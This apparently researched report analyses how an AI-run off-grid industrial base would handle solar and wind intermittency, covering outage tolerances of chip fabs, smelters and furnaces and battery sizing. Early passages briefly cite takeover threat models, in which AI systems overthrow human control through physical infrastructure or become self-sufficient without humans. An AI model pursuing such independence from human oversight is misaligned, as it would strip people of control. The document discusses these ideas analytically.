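# Energy storage and intermittency for an off-grid automated industrial base

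## What an off-grid automated industrial base is, and why variable power is a problem for it

An off-grid automated industrial base is a group of factories and computers that makes all its own electricity, has no connection to a public grid, and uses AI systems and robots for labour. Nobody has built one. People who write about the future of AI imagine one that contains most of heavy industry, including mines, smelters that turn ore into metal, furnaces for steel and glass, fabs (plants that make computer chips on silicon wafers), robot factories, and the data centres that house the AI in charge.

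The parts supply one another. Robots dig the ore, the metal goes into machines, and the chips go into data centres and more robots. A share of everything goes into new solar panels, cables and wind turbines so the base can grow.

Almost all of this runs on electricity, or on heat that electricity can supply. Most smelters and fabs are designed to run around the clock, but the sun sets every evening and the wind can drop for days. This variation in solar and wind output is called intermittency. A base powered by sun and wind has to store electricity, install far more panels than it needs on an average day, keep fuel for backup generators, or let some of its factories stop. The first three require equipment that a self-building industry has to make itself, using machines that could otherwise be making more mines, robots and chips. Letting factories stop reduces output. The question here is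 how much growth the base would lose in these ways.

### Who discusses such an industry, and why its power supply matters

The idea belongs to a small literature on what would happen to physical production if AI could do all human work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar that its publisher calls rough, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar picture a large set of machines, spread over many factories, that can together make every part any of them contains, rather than a single robot that copies itself. They tentatively estimate that the number of robots might at first double in about a year.

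Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimated a similar pace using a different method. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) bases its calculation on the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other. The fast-growing economy in that calculation makes machinery, materials, energy and factories, with few consumer goods, and robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes do the work.

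These writers care about speed because it affects political power. Binder points out that a country with a small population and a large automated industry could produce more weapons than a much more populous rival. Forethought also worries that a faster build-out would bring the danger of an AI takeover closer, because many of the ways AI systems might overthrow human control depend on factories, robots and other physical infrastructure that they command.

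AI still depends on people for electricity, among other things. The research group AI Impacts points out that people run the power stations on the grid that today's systems use, and make replacements for the countless station parts that break. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has based a forecasting milestone on this dependence. She defines "self-sufficient AI" as a population of AI systems, together with the industry that makes and powers their chips, that could go on copying itself if every human died. In one of her examples, the AI systems can do everything, but people have kept the job of building and maintaining power plants. If those people vanished, the AI systems might struggle to build and deploy enough robots to keep the grid running, though she allows that they might find a way.

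Opinions differ widely on when AI could pass this milestone. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Lee's main reason is that, in his experience, machines in the physical world take much longer to spread than software does.

An off-grid base is only one possible form of self-sufficient AI, since AI systems could also run the grid that exists. It is the form in which power matters most. A factory on a public grid depends on the people who operate that grid, and they can disconnect it. A factory with its own panels does not, but it also loses what the grid provided, which is electricity at any hour from someone else's power stations. (A company might accept that trade for duller reasons, such as a long wait for a grid connection.)

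### Power, energy and capacity factor

Power is the rate at which a device uses or makes electricity at a given moment, and energy is the total over a period of time. Power is measured in watts. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) is a million and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. Energy is measured in watt-hours, where one watt-hour is one watt for one hour, and the larger units are the kilowatt-hour (kWh), megawatt-hour (MWh) and gigawatt-hour (GWh). *Measuring electricity*, from the US government's energy statistics office, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40-watt bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours, or 0.2 kWh, over five hours.

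Anything that stores electricity has both a power rating and an energy capacity. A battery that can deliver up to 1 GW and hold 4 GWh has a storage duration of four hours, which is how long a full charge lasts at full output. The power rating alone is not enough to work out whether a battery will last until morning.

Describing a power station also takes two figures, because few run at full power all the time. Capacity is the most a plant can produce. EIA's *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* defines the capacity factor as the plant's actual output over a period, as a percentage of the most it could have produced in that period. A solar farm with a capacity factor of 25% runs for roughly half the hours of the year, mostly below its maximum, and generates a quarter of what it would at constant full power.

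The figures for 2025 in EIA's *Table 4.08.B. Capacity Factors for Utility Scale Generators Primarily Using Non-Fossil Fuels* cover large American plants:

| Source | 2025 average | Lowest month | Highest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 24.0% | 13.1% (December) | 31.9% (June and July) |
| Wind | 33.8% | 23.1% (September) | 43.1% (March) |
| Hydroelectric | 34.4% | 24.9% (October) | 42.8% (May) |
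| Geothermal | 65.9% | 63.3% (August) | 69.9% (January) |
| Nuclear | 91.1% | 81.0% (October) | 99.2% (December) |

A base that needs a constant 1 GW, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, uses 24 GWh a day. Panels with a capacity of 1 GW deliver a little under 6 GWh a day at the American average, and perhaps 8 GWh at a very sunny site. That is between a quarter and a third of what the base uses, all of it in daylight. Matching the daily total therefore takes 3 to 4 GW of panels. Even then, the panels would produce several times what the factories can use at noon and nothing at midnight.

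### Four timescales of variability

Suppose the same base installs 4.2 GW of solar panels. At the average American capacity factor, they would generate an average of 24 GWh a day over the year, which matches the base's demand. Over shorter periods, supply and demand differ, and the gaps come in four sizes that need different equipment.

The shortest power shortfalls last for seconds. An electrical system has to produce power at the instant its users draw it. If supply and demand don't match, the voltage or frequency shifts until protective switches disconnect equipment. A bank of cloud crossing a solar field, a gust at a wind farm or a fault in a single converter can cause this. On a large public grid, the momentum of hundreds of heavy spinning generators helps keep the system stable, and losing one plant has little effect. Solar panels have no moving parts and so no momentum, and an off-grid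 base has no neighbouring grid to draw on. The missing energy is small (ten seconds at 1 GW is 2.8 MWh), but it has to be supplied at full power almost immediately.

Night is the most obvious gap in supply and the most predictable. If the panels cover the load for ten hours of an average day, the other fourteen hours need 14 GWh from somewhere else, which is five thousand times the energy of the ten-second dip. Wind helps because it often blows at night, but its timing is irregular.

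Variable power also causes multi-day shortfalls, when solar and wind output together stay well below demand for several days. If thick cloud cut the panels to a fifth of their usual output for three days, the base would fall short by about 58 GWh, and a battery sized for one night would be empty before the second morning. Public grids soften these shortfalls by importing power from places with better weather, which an off-grid base on one site can't do.

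The slowest variation is seasonal. If the panels' output follows the American monthly averages for 2025, the base gets about 32 GWh a day in June and about 13 GWh a day in December, against a steady need of 24. In December alone, the base falls about 340 GWh short, or two weeks of consumption. From October to March, the deficit totals about 1,000 GWh, roughly six weeks of consumption. The summer surplus would just cover this deficit if the base could store all of the surplus until winter without losses.

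That swing is much smaller near the equator and much larger in northern Europe. American wind was weakest in late summer and stronger in winter, so a base that took half its yearly energy from wind and half from solar panels would get about 85% of its average supply in December, compared with 55% from panels alone. These figures are monthly averages for the whole country, so they don't show the windless, overcast weeks that would trouble a single site.

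The 1 GW base's energy shortfall ranges from about 3 MWh for a ten-second dip to about a million MWh for a winter. Storage for longer shortfalls is also used less often. A battery that covers the night fills and empties about 365 times a year, while a store that carries summer electricity into winter does so once. If both cost the same per kWh of capacity, each kWh the winter store delivers costs several hundred times as much. A technology that is affordable for covering the night may therefore be too expensive for covering the winter.

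### The claim under test

The arithmetic above may suggest that the need to even out sun and wind power would seriously slow an off-grid base's growth. That conclusion rests on four premises.

1. The base would depend mainly on sun and wind for its electricity.
2. Its key processes need almost unbroken power.
3. Making variable power continuous takes large amounts of storage and extra generation.
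4. That storage and generation would cost enough energy, material or time to slow the base's growth substantially.

All four premises have to hold, at least roughly, for the conclusion to follow. If most of the factories could stop at sunset without harm, the base would need a much smaller battery, and the difficulty of making batteries would matter less. Premise 3 could be true and premise 4 false, because a base might need an enormous quantity of storage and still make it quickly if automated factories could produce it easily. Making the storage also has to use up whatever limits the base's growth. If the base were waiting on new chip fabs and had electrical equipment to spare, some extra work for the battery factories might not slow its growth at all.

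"Substantially" also needs defining. Nobody worried about military advantage or AI takeover would think it a serious slowdown if an industry took thirteen months to double in size instead of twelve, but they would if it took three years instead of one.

Premise 1 is that the base depends on sun and wind. Solar panels are attractive because they need no fuel deliveries, can go almost anywhere with open ground, and come in small identical units that suit mass production by robots. But the base could instead burn coal or gas, sit beside a river or a geothermal field, or build nuclear reactors, which ran at 91% of capacity in the United States in 2025. Binder expects an automated economy to use up cheap oil after growing severalfold, but thinks coal and gas could power it for far longer, with climate damage as the real limit. On Binder's account, an economy that chose not to burn them would turn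 to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and would keep growing, but more slowly.

Each of these alternatives has drawbacks. Good rivers and geothermal fields exist only in certain places and are limited in size, which matters more each time the base doubles in size. Hydroelectric output also varies with the seasons. Reactors need a fuel industry, and American ones cut their output to refuel every 18 to 24 months, according to EIA's *How much electricity does a power plant generate?*, so a base with a single reactor would still need backup power for those weeks. Even so, a modest base on top of a gas field could avoid most of the problem of variable power for years. Premise 1 is more plausible for a base that has outgrown its local fuel and rivers, or whose owners refuse to burn fuel, than for one that has just started.

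## How long chip fabs, smelters and furnaces can go without power

Premise 2 is that the base's key processes need almost unbroken power. Engineers often describe fabs and smelters as needing an uninterruptible supply, but that term covers three separate needs. Equipment needs ride-through, the ability to keep working during a voltage dip or a cut of up to a few seconds. A plant that has stopped production may still need holding power, a reduced supply that prevents damage. Only a plant that must produce continuously needs full power around the clock.

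Riding through a brief power cut, idling overnight and working overnight require very different amounts of storage. A large chip fab could plausibly draw a steady 100 MW. It would need 28 kWh to get through a one-second cut, which is less than many electric car batteries hold. Running through a fourteen-hour night would take 1,400 MWh, or 700 MWh if the fab stopped work at sunset and drew half its usual power until morning.

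How quickly backup power must start depends on the process's interruption tolerance, which is how long the process can go without power before the outage damages its product or equipment. This tolerance is a fraction of a second for some chipmaking tools and days for an arc furnace between batches.

### What a voltage dip does to a fab

A fab makes chips by adding, patterning and removing thin layers on silicon wafers. This takes up to 1,000 precise steps over several months, according to the consultant Pareekh Jain in *Why chip fabs can’t afford to stop* (Singal, 2026). Many of the steps take place in a vacuum chamber, where pumps, heaters, gas valves and a radio-frequency generator must all work together. If the voltage drops, the most sensitive of these parts may switch off to protect its electronics. The tool then stops partway through a layer, and the wafer inside can become scrap, wasting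 weeks of work.

SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, publishes a standard, SEMI F47, for the voltage dips that a tool should survive. According to *Conforming to SEMI F47 Voltage Sag Tolerance*, a guide from the power-supply maker Astrodyne TDI, equipment has to keep operating when the voltage falls to 80% of normal for one second, to 70% for half a second, or to 50% for a fifth of a second. Schneider Electric, which sells equipment to protect fabs, warns that much shorter dips, of only 10 to 20 milliseconds, halt etching and lithography (the step that prints the circuit pattern). The difference may be because none of the standard's three tests is a complete loss of voltage.

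Tools that pass the F47 test still stop in service. Stephens, in *SEMI Voltage Sag Immunity Task Force Workshop held at SEMICON West* (2025), attributes this partly to voltage dips that the test leaves out. Large factories take alternating current over three conductors, or phases. F47 requires tests with dips on one phase and on two, but not on all three at once, although three-phase dips account for up to 20% of downtime incidents. Laboratories may also choose between two ways of simulating a two-phase dip, and many manufacturers have certified their tools with the one that is easier to generate, which doesn't match the dips that occur in real fabs.

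Stephens leads the SEMI task force that wants to fix this. It proposes to make the realistic two-phase test the preferred method and to recommend some three-phase testing without requiring it for certification, so a certified tool could still fail during a three-phase dip. The task force planned to put a draft to a ballot in March 2026.

That gap is a bigger concern for an off-grid base than for most sites. A tree branch on a public power line often affects only one or two phases, but the sudden loss of a large converter or a block of solar panels would usually pull down all three, and the base has no neighbouring grid to support them. However, an industry that builds its own tools can hold them to a stricter standard than F47, and doing so takes very little energy.

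Some fabs can already keep running through power dips as long as the longest in the standard. TechPowerUp reported that some of the chipmaker TSMC's plants had dips of 0.4 to 1 second during a power failure in Taiwan, and that the company expected a negligible effect on production. The same failure disturbed equipment at a plant run by another chipmaker, UMC, which had to restart the equipment.

### Cuts that last minutes

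Ride-through no longer helps once the power is off for minutes, and even a cut that short can lead to the loss of weeks of output. On 15 June 2019 the fabs at Yokkaichi in Japan, which Western Digital and Toshiba Memory ran jointly, lost power for 13 minutes, which damaged both wafers and machines. Shilov (2019), in *Western Digital*, reports that Western Digital lost about 6 exabytes (6 billion gigabytes) of flash memory, about half of what it supplied in a quarter.

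Shilov (2019) reported in *Toshiba & WD NAND Production Hit By Power Outage* that in late June the partners expected to resume operations by mid-July. It took until around the start of August for nearly all the equipment to return to normal. Western Digital put its total cost at $315 million to $339 million. Toshiba published no figure, but if it lost as much, the two companies together lost well over $600 million. About 22 MWh of stored energy for every 100 MW the site drew would have kept everything running through the outage.

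Samsung had a similar accident at its fab in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, in March 2018. A 30-minute power cut damaged up to 60,000 wafers, equal to 11% of Samsung's flash output for the month and 3.5% of the world's (Ramseyer, 2018, *Samsung Power Outage Kills 3.5% Of Global Flash For March*). Samsung had to throw away every wafer on the production lines, losing about 50 billion won ($45 million), according to KED Global's *Natural disasters further tighten global chip supply* (2021).

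But the length of a power cut is a poor guide to how much output is lost. In November 2024 the chipmaker Vanguard's fab in Taoyuan, Taiwan, lost power for 24 minutes, nearly twice as long as the cut at Yokkaichi. TrendForce expected this to affect less than 5% of the quarter's output, in *Power Cut Over 20 Minutes at Vanguard’s Taoyuan Fab on November 11th* (2024). Vanguard specialises in older kinds of chip, which take fewer steps to make, and that may explain some of the difference. Differences in which tools had backup power probably explain some of it too.

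Dresden allows a closer comparison, because one cut hit three chipmakers at once. In September 2021 a stray foil balloon short-circuited a substation and disrupted the city's power for 20 minutes. As Bloomberg's *Stray Balloon Triggers Chip-Making Outages at German Plants* describes, Bosch restarted its fab the same afternoon, while Infineon's stayed down until the following evening. GlobalFoundries, which had two energy plants on its site, suffered only limited disruption. (Schneider Electric also mentions a blackout in Dresden in 2026 that hit major fabs, but gives no date, duration or losses, so the 2021 cut is much the better evidence.)

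After the balloon incident, a GlobalFoundries spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had become more determined to be completely independent of the public grid within five years. The company saw leaving the grid as a way to get steadier power, but its on-site plants burn gas and can run at night.

During the same power cut, small backup supplies kept basic systems running at two plants, but not production. At one of the stopped fabs, Evertiq reports, an emergency generator powered pumps, emergency lighting and IT systems. Bosch's emergency supply maintained the most important building and security functions. Both companies still had to check for damage as they restarted their plants.

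### Stopping a fab on purpose

All of these cuts came without notice, but most power shortfalls at a solar-powered base would be predictable. Sunset times are known years ahead, and forecasters can usually predict a cloudy spell days ahead, so the base could choose when to stop a fab and finish the most delicate steps first.

Samsung's chip plant in Austin, Texas, shut down in February 2021 after a winter storm crippled the Texas grid and the local utility ordered large industrial users to stop operating. King (2021) reported in *Texas power failures shut down chip factories* that the utility gave Samsung notice, and that the company said it had been able to protect its equipment and the wafers in production. A Samsung official told KED Global the day after the shutdown that it had caused no significant damage, although a longer stoppage could bring further losses.

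Singal reports that the fab stayed offline for nearly a month, far longer than the storm lasted. Arun Mampazhy, a semiconductor analyst whom Singal interviewed, says restarts take time because each complex machine has to return to its optimal condition, and engineers may run test wafers through it and study the results before they process production wafers.

Fabs that make newer chips seem to take longer to restart. Danish Faruqui, who runs the consultancy Fab Economics, told Singal that after a seven-day strike a fab making 28-nanometre chips might need two weeks to return to full production, compared with four to six weeks for a fab making more advanced 3-nanometre chips. The power stays on during a strike, so these estimates don't directly apply to a blackout. Some restarts are much faster. After Taiwan's big earthquake in 2024, chipmakers reportedly had about 70% of the affected tools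 working within ten hours.

Even ten hours is too long for a plant that would have to stop every evening, though a fab could perhaps shut down for one bad fortnight each winter and lose several more weeks of output. Between those extremes, a base might pause only the production tools and keep the fab's supporting systems running. The clean-room filter fans, chillers and pumps for very pure water typically use about half of a fab's electricity, so the fab would still need around half of its full power during a pause. Wafers can wait only a limited time at some points, because a freshly cleaned surface starts to oxidise, so the controllers would have to schedule the pause around those limits.

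The fab also depends on suppliers whose machines need power. In September 2025, an electrical fault at a Linde plant stopped the flow of industrial gases to TSMC's fab in Arizona. Culpium's *TSMC Arizona Outage Saw Fab Halt, Apple Wafers Scrapped* reported a shutdown of at least a few hours and thousands of scrapped wafers. TSMC confirmed the power failure at its supplier but did not confirm any losses, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona*, which adds that the fab never lost power and has its own generators. At an off-grid base, the gas plant would need the same protection against power loss as the fab, or tanks with enough gas to supply the fab while the plant is down.

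### Why aluminium pots freeze

Aluminium smelters tolerate longer cuts than fabs do, but they use far more electricity. A smelter makes metal in rows of carbon-lined steel boxes called pots. Each pot holds aluminium oxide dissolved in molten salts, mostly cryolite, at about 960 °C. An electric current passes from carbon blocks at the top to the lining at the bottom and splits the oxide into aluminium and oxygen. The aluminium sinks, and the oxygen combines with the carbon blocks.

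The current that drives aluminium smelting also keeps the bath molten. On Line 5 at the Aluminium Bahrain (Alba) smelter, 336 pots ran at 386,000 amps. Pots usually work at a little over 4 volts, so each would have drawn about 1.6 MW and the whole line about 540 MW, more than half the demand of the 1 GW base. Roughly half of the energy drives the chemical reaction and the rest escapes as heat.

That heat loss sets the time limit. A pot that loses 0.8 MW gives up about 2.9 gigajoules of heat an hour. If it holds 10 tonnes of bath, freezing the bath releases about 5 gigajoules. The bath would therefore be solid in a little under two hours, but heat from the molten aluminium and the hot lining delays this. This rough estimate agrees with smelters' experience that cuts of less than two hours are usually harmless and cuts of four to six hours are dangerous.

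Solid bath hardly conducts, so operators can't restart a frozen pot by switching the current back on. They have to clear out or reheat each one, then bring the pots back a few at a time. The carbon lining may also crack as it cools, which shortens the pot's life even if the restart succeeds.

A row of pots, or potline, is also vulnerable because the pots are wired in series, so a break at one stops the current in all of them. In April 2017, a blackout hit all of Alba's potlines, and after the power returned, a connection failed at a single pot on Line 5. The line went another three hours without current while workers welded emergency conductors around the break. It froze, and Alba had to shut down 274 of the line's 336 pots.

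Alba had another long interruption in 2024, this time caused by a fault inside the plant. The pots went without current for eight hours, about 60% of them froze, and the restart took 44 days.

Other smelters have taken longer to recover, even when they lost only part of their capacity. A power failure in February 2022 shut a quarter of the capacity at Albras, a smelter in Brazil. In *Power failure at Albras causes shutdown of 25% of capacity* (2022), the metal producer Norsk Hydro expected to restart the first pots early in the second quarter and return to normal only in the fourth. At Hydro's plant in Karmøy, Norway, operators restored power at a lower current after a failure and took 45 pots out of production to keep the rest stable. Argus Media's *Outage at Hydro Norwegian aluminium plant* gave an early estimate of two to three months to return to normal.

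Operators who know that power will be short can keep the pots hot on a reduced supply. At the Kitimat smelter in Canada, Rio Tinto has put pots into a "sleeping mode" of this kind for 72 hours. A pot that normally loses half its power as heat needs roughly that much to hold its temperature, and less if workers cover it well or let some of the bath freeze around the edges. The direct current still makes a little aluminium. Holding pots at around 50% power halves the overnight storage a smelter needs, but the 540 MW line would still use about 3,800 MWh in a fourteen-hour night.

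A smelter can also disturb the power system that feeds it. In an older guide for smelters with their own power stations, the electrical equipment maker ABB warns that a potline may trip more than five times in its first year, each time removing 600 MW of demand at once. On a 1 GW off-grid system, generators and batteries would suddenly lose more than half their load. ABB also allows for daily swings of 15 MW from anode effects, which happen when a pot runs short of aluminium oxide and a layer of gas under the carbon anodes sharply raises its voltage.

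In ABB's guide, a new potline's demand rises by only 3.5 MW a day during startup, so a 600 MW line takes nearly six months to reach full power. An experienced crew can restart a line much faster, as Alba did in 44 days, and robots working around the clock might be faster still. Each lining must still be heated slowly, because it can crack if it warms too quickly.

### Furnaces, kilns and silicon reactors

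An electric arc furnace tolerates power cuts better than a smelter because it melts scrap steel in batches. Operators load the scrap, lower graphite rods towards it, and melt it with an electric arc in about an hour before pouring out the steel. Between batches, the furnace can stand idle with almost no power. If power fails during a batch, the steel starts to solidify, but the arc can often melt it again if power returns soon. The machines that cast the steel tolerate interruptions less well because they need a steady flow of liquid metal and cooling water once a cast has begun.

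In August 2026, an unplanned outage at Algoma Steel's own power station in Canada stopped the company's arc furnace. *Canadian steel producer Algoma halts production amid unplanned outage* (Arnoldi, 2026) reported that the company kept finishing and shipping steel while the furnace was down. These later stages could continue because steel, unlike molten cryolite, can be stockpiled.

Glass furnaces have to stay hot for years. The base needs them partly to make the glass fronts of its solar panels. A large furnace holds hundreds of tonnes of melted glass at around 1,500 °C, and that mass cools slowly, so the melt can usually go several hours without heating. Cooling fans and water pumps need power back sooner, because they protect parts of the furnace wall from the hot glass. If the glass solidifies, the brickwork can crack as it shrinks, and cooling, repairs and reheating take weeks. Holding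 the melt at temperature takes perhaps a fifth to a half of full power, depending on the design and insulation.

The panels also need polysilicon, the very pure silicon used to make solar cells. The usual reactor grows it on thin silicon rods, which an electric current heats to about 1,100 °C while a silicon-bearing gas flows past. A batch takes several days. If the current stops, the rods cool within minutes, may crack or fall, and conduct poorly once cold, so a power cut can spoil the whole batch. Keeping the rods hot without growing silicon would save little electricity, because most of the reactor's power replaces the heat that the rods radiate to the cold walls.

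A cement kiln that stops turning while hot sags under its own weight and can bend permanently. The kiln is a steel tube, often more than 50 metres long, that turns slowly while limestone and clay inside it heat to about 1,450 °C. Plants therefore fit a small backup motor that keeps the tube turning and needs only a few percent of the plant's normal electrical load. The kiln can then cool without bending, but warming it again takes a day or more, because heating it too fast breaks the brick lining.

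For plants that make cement, steel and most other solid products, the cheapest way to get through a cloudy week may be to stockpile the product beforehand. A polysilicon reactor can finish one batch before a forecast shortfall and delay the next, but smelters and glass furnaces have no such break between batches.

### Faults that storage cannot fix

Several of the worst stoppages had little to do with a shortage of electricity. In October 2025, a transformer fault stopped one of the potlines at Century Aluminum's Grundartangi smelter in Iceland, cutting the plant's output by two-thirds. S&P Global reported in January 2026 that the stoppage would last 11 to 12 months. Century Aluminum had the transformers repaired and began restarting pots in April 2026, several months ahead of plan, and expected close to full production by the end of July (Century Aluminum, 2026).

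No battery on the supply side of those transformers would have helped, because its power could not have reached the pots. The same is true of the broken connection at Alba in 2017 and Alba's internal fault in 2024. TRIMET's aluminium smelter in Essen, Germany, also had a failure inside the plant in 2016. An off-grid base would still face all of these risks. It would avoid blackouts that spread across a public grid, like the one in Spain in April 2025. AlCircle's *Alcoa resumes San Ciprián smelter restart, facing economic loss first* describes how that blackout interrupted the restart of a smelter there. But the base would depend on its own power plant, and those fail too, as the outage at Algoma shows.

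The remedy for internal faults is redundancy, which means installing more equipment than normal operation needs. A smelter that needs four transformers to feed a potline can install five. If one fails, switches isolate it and the other four carry the load during the repair.

A spare transformer can greatly reduce downtime. If a plant's only transformer is out of service 1% of the time, that is about 88 hours a year. With two identical transformers that fail independently and can each carry the whole load, both are out only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Failures are often not independent, however. A fire can spread from one transformer to the next, and a software error can switch off both. Designers therefore separate the spare from the original, give it a different cable route, and try to avoid shared controls.

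Redundancy is harder to arrange inside the potline, because the same current runs through every pot in turn. Keeping ready-made conductors that robots can quickly clamp around a broken pot makes far more sense than building a spare potline. They would replace the three hours of welding that proved so damaging for Alba in 2017. Spare transformers would also help. Century Aluminum ordered permanent replacements for Grundartangi, but expected them only in the autumn of 2026, about a year after the failure. A base that makes its own transformers could shorten that wait or keep a spare on site. These preparations take some copper, steel and factory time, but very little energy storage.

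### How the processes compare

Premise 2 is right about unplanned power cuts but overstates the need for full power. Fabs, smelters and polysilicon reactors can lose weeks of output to an interruption of minutes or hours, so an off-grid base needs backup power for them. However, arc furnaces and cement works can stop if operators prepare for it, and smelters, glass furnaces and fabs can run on reduced power for a time. Whether the base needs a huge battery therefore depends on how much production operators are willing to give up at night, as well as how much holding power the plants need.

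Most of the tolerances and restart times for fabs and smelters in the table come from the outages above. The other figures, including all the shares of holding power, are rough engineering estimates that will vary with plant design.

| Process | Interruption tolerance | Holding power, as a share of full load | Restart time after a damaging or long stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fab | Under a second for sensitive tools; a cut of minutes can ruin wafers across the plant | About half, with clean rooms kept ready | Hours to several weeks |
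| Aluminium smelter | About 2 hours; 4 to 6 hours is dangerous | About half | Six weeks to nine months or more, if many pots freeze |
| Glass furnace | Several hours, if cooling systems have backup power | A fifth to a half | Weeks, if the glass solidifies |
| Polysilicon reactor | Seconds to minutes during a batch | Most of full load | Several days, with the batch lost |
| Cement kiln | Minutes if the hot kiln stands still; much longer if a backup motor turns it | A few percent of electrical load, for turning only | One to three days from cold |
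| Electric arc furnace | Days or longer between batches; perhaps an hour during one | Close to zero between batches | Minutes to hours |

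## Batteries, from voltage dips to the night

Premise 3 is that making variable power continuous takes large amounts of storage and extra generation. Batteries are the obvious candidate for covering both gaps that last seconds, which require extremely fast control, and the night, which requires a very large battery.

### Keeping voltage and frequency steady

A public grid carries alternating current, whose voltage rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. In a coal, gas or hydroelectric station, a heavy rotor turns in step with this cycle. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, rotors all over the grid slow slightly, and the kinetic energy they lose makes up the difference. This effect, called inertia, gives the turbines a few seconds to take in more steam, gas or water before the frequency falls too far.

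Large generators with a combined capacity of 1 GW typically hold enough energy in their rotors for about four seconds of full output, or 1.1 MWh. If a 50 Hz system of that size lost a tenth of its supply, its frequency would start to fall at about 0.6 Hz per second. Many grids begin to disconnect customers at around 49 Hz, so the automatic controls would have less than two seconds to respond.

Solar panels and batteries have no rotors and produce direct current, which electronic devices called inverters turn into alternating current. Thorncraft (2026) explains in *Grid-Forming Inverters (GFI)* that many inverters are grid-following, meaning they measure an existing wave, synchronise with it and inject current. A base with only grid-following inverters would have no wave to follow and could not run.

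*System security planning in Australia's energy transition*, by Mohammadi, quotes the definition of a grid-forming inverter used by AEMO, Australia's grid operator. The inverter sets the size and timing of its own voltage locally and holds them constant over short periods. When a furnace switches on and disturbs the nearby voltage, the mismatch between the inverter's voltage and the network's drives more current out of the inverter before any software has to react. The controls then lower the frequency slightly as the load rises. Every other inverter can measure that drop and raise its own output, so hundreds of batteries can share the load without a central controller.

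Some grid-forming batteries also imitate inertia by injecting extra power when the frequency starts to change. Tesla, which sells such batteries, warns in *The Role of Grid-Forming Inverters in Providing Inertia* that not every manufacturer's grid-forming product can do this.

Ten grid-forming batteries with a combined output of 1,070 MW were running on Australia's main grid by late 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Australia's grid-forming battery storage pipeline extends to nearly a hundred projects* (2025). That is roughly the full load of the 1 GW base, although the Australian batteries share their grid with many spinning generators. AEMO's *Engineering Roadmap Execution Reports* describe a scoping study by AEMO and the local network company of what it would take to run Tasmania, where demand averages a little over 1 GW, without spinning generators.

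One doubt is whether batteries can supply enough current during a short circuit. A spinning generator briefly feeds several times its normal current into the short circuit, and protective switches rely on that surge to detect the fault. The transistors in a battery's inverter would burn out at such currents, so its controls cap the output at perhaps 1.1 to 1.5 times normal. Energy-Storage.news' *Grid-forming BESS not yet confirmed for minimum system strength in Australia* reports that AEMO has not yet accepted grid-forming batteries as a source of the minimum system strength its grid requires, and that it plans to collect data on how they behave during faults.

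A new base has an easier task than Australia because it can choose protective switches that detect small fault currents. It can also install synchronous condensers, heavy spinning machines that burn no fuel and supply inertia and fault current. Neither remedy needs much stored energy.

### Bridging a cut and restarting a dead system

Fabs put uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) close to sensitive equipment so that a fault in the factory's wiring doesn't cut the tools off from their backup. The most protective type converts all incoming power to direct current and then back to alternating current, with a battery connected between the two conversions. When the supply fails, the battery keeps feeding the output without a gap. Cheaper types pass the incoming power straight through and switch to the battery only when they detect a failure. This can take around 10 milliseconds, which is as long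 as the shortest dips that Schneider Electric says can halt etching.

A UPS usually holds enough energy for a few minutes, which gives a backup generator time to start or lets the operators stop the tools safely.

The whole system can still go down, for example if a software error disconnects every inverter at once. On a public grid, a power station that is restarting can run its pumps, controls and switches on electricity from neighbouring stations. An off-grid base has to restart without outside power, which engineers call a black start.

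Restarting the network begins with one grid-forming battery, which creates an AC voltage on a small section. Suddenly connecting a transformer to full voltage can over-magnetise its core and make it draw several times its normal current, more than an inverter can supply. The battery's inverter can avoid this by starting at zero volts with the transformers already connected and raising the voltage gradually. Other batteries and solar inverters then synchronise with that voltage, and controllers reconnect the factories in blocks small enough to keep the frequency within limits.

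Much of the research on this last stage still relies on simulation. Zheng, Maharjan and Wang (*Grid Edge Intelligence-Assisted Model Predictive Framework for Black Start of Distribution Systems*, 2025) argue that existing methods for restarting from grid-forming batteries often ignore the limits on frequency and synchronisation. Their method predicts how much small power sources and flexible demand on customers' premises can help, and uses special switches to join sections that are already running. They tested it on a standard model of a local network with 123 connection points, which is far smaller than an industrial base.

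*A Black Start Strategy for Hydrogen-integrated Renewable Grids with Energy Storage Systems* (2025) found that the best restart plan depends on the battery's capacity, location and initial charge. The base's batteries would be nearly empty just before dawn, so operators would have to reserve some energy for restarting after a blackout. A reserve of 100 MWh, under 1% of what the base needs to store for a night, could run 20 MW of pumps and controls for five hours, but it would not keep a potline hot. A 540 MW potline needs about 270 MW of holding power within roughly two hours, so the base needs either a reserve several times larger or a generator.

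### Sizing a battery for the night

The energy capacity that a battery needs follows from a short formula:

battery capacity = night load × hours ÷ (usable depth × discharge efficiency)

The 1 GW base needs 14 GWh over a fourteen-hour night. Emptying cells completely wears them faster, so a reasonable usable depth, the share of the battery's capacity that operators are willing to use, is 90%. If 95% of the energy leaving the cells reaches the factories, the battery has to hold 14 ÷ (0.90 × 0.95), or 16.4 GWh. Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run close to 24/365* pairs a similar 17 GWh of batteries with 6 GW of panels to supply a constant 1 GW in sunny cities.

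The result is proportional to the load and the length of the night. A sixteen-hour winter night at full power takes 18.7 GWh. If the factories drop to half power after sunset, a fourteen-hour night takes 8.2 GWh.

Most projects also oversize their batteries by 15–25%, according to ACCURE, which sells battery-monitoring software. ACCURE also finds that estimates of remaining charge are commonly wrong by 15 percentage points, because the voltage of lithium iron phosphate cells, the usual type in large batteries, barely changes as they empty. On a 16.4 GWh battery, that error equals more than two hours of supply for the whole base. An off-grid base that misjudged its charge would have to shut something down at short notice, because it couldn't buy power elsewhere as a grid operator can.

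For the battery industry, 16.4 GWh is large but not extraordinary. Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage unlocks the era of 'anytime solar'* (2026) cites a forecast of 459 GWh of new storage batteries worldwide in 2026, enough to carry about 28 such bases through the night.

### Power capacity, energy capacity and wear

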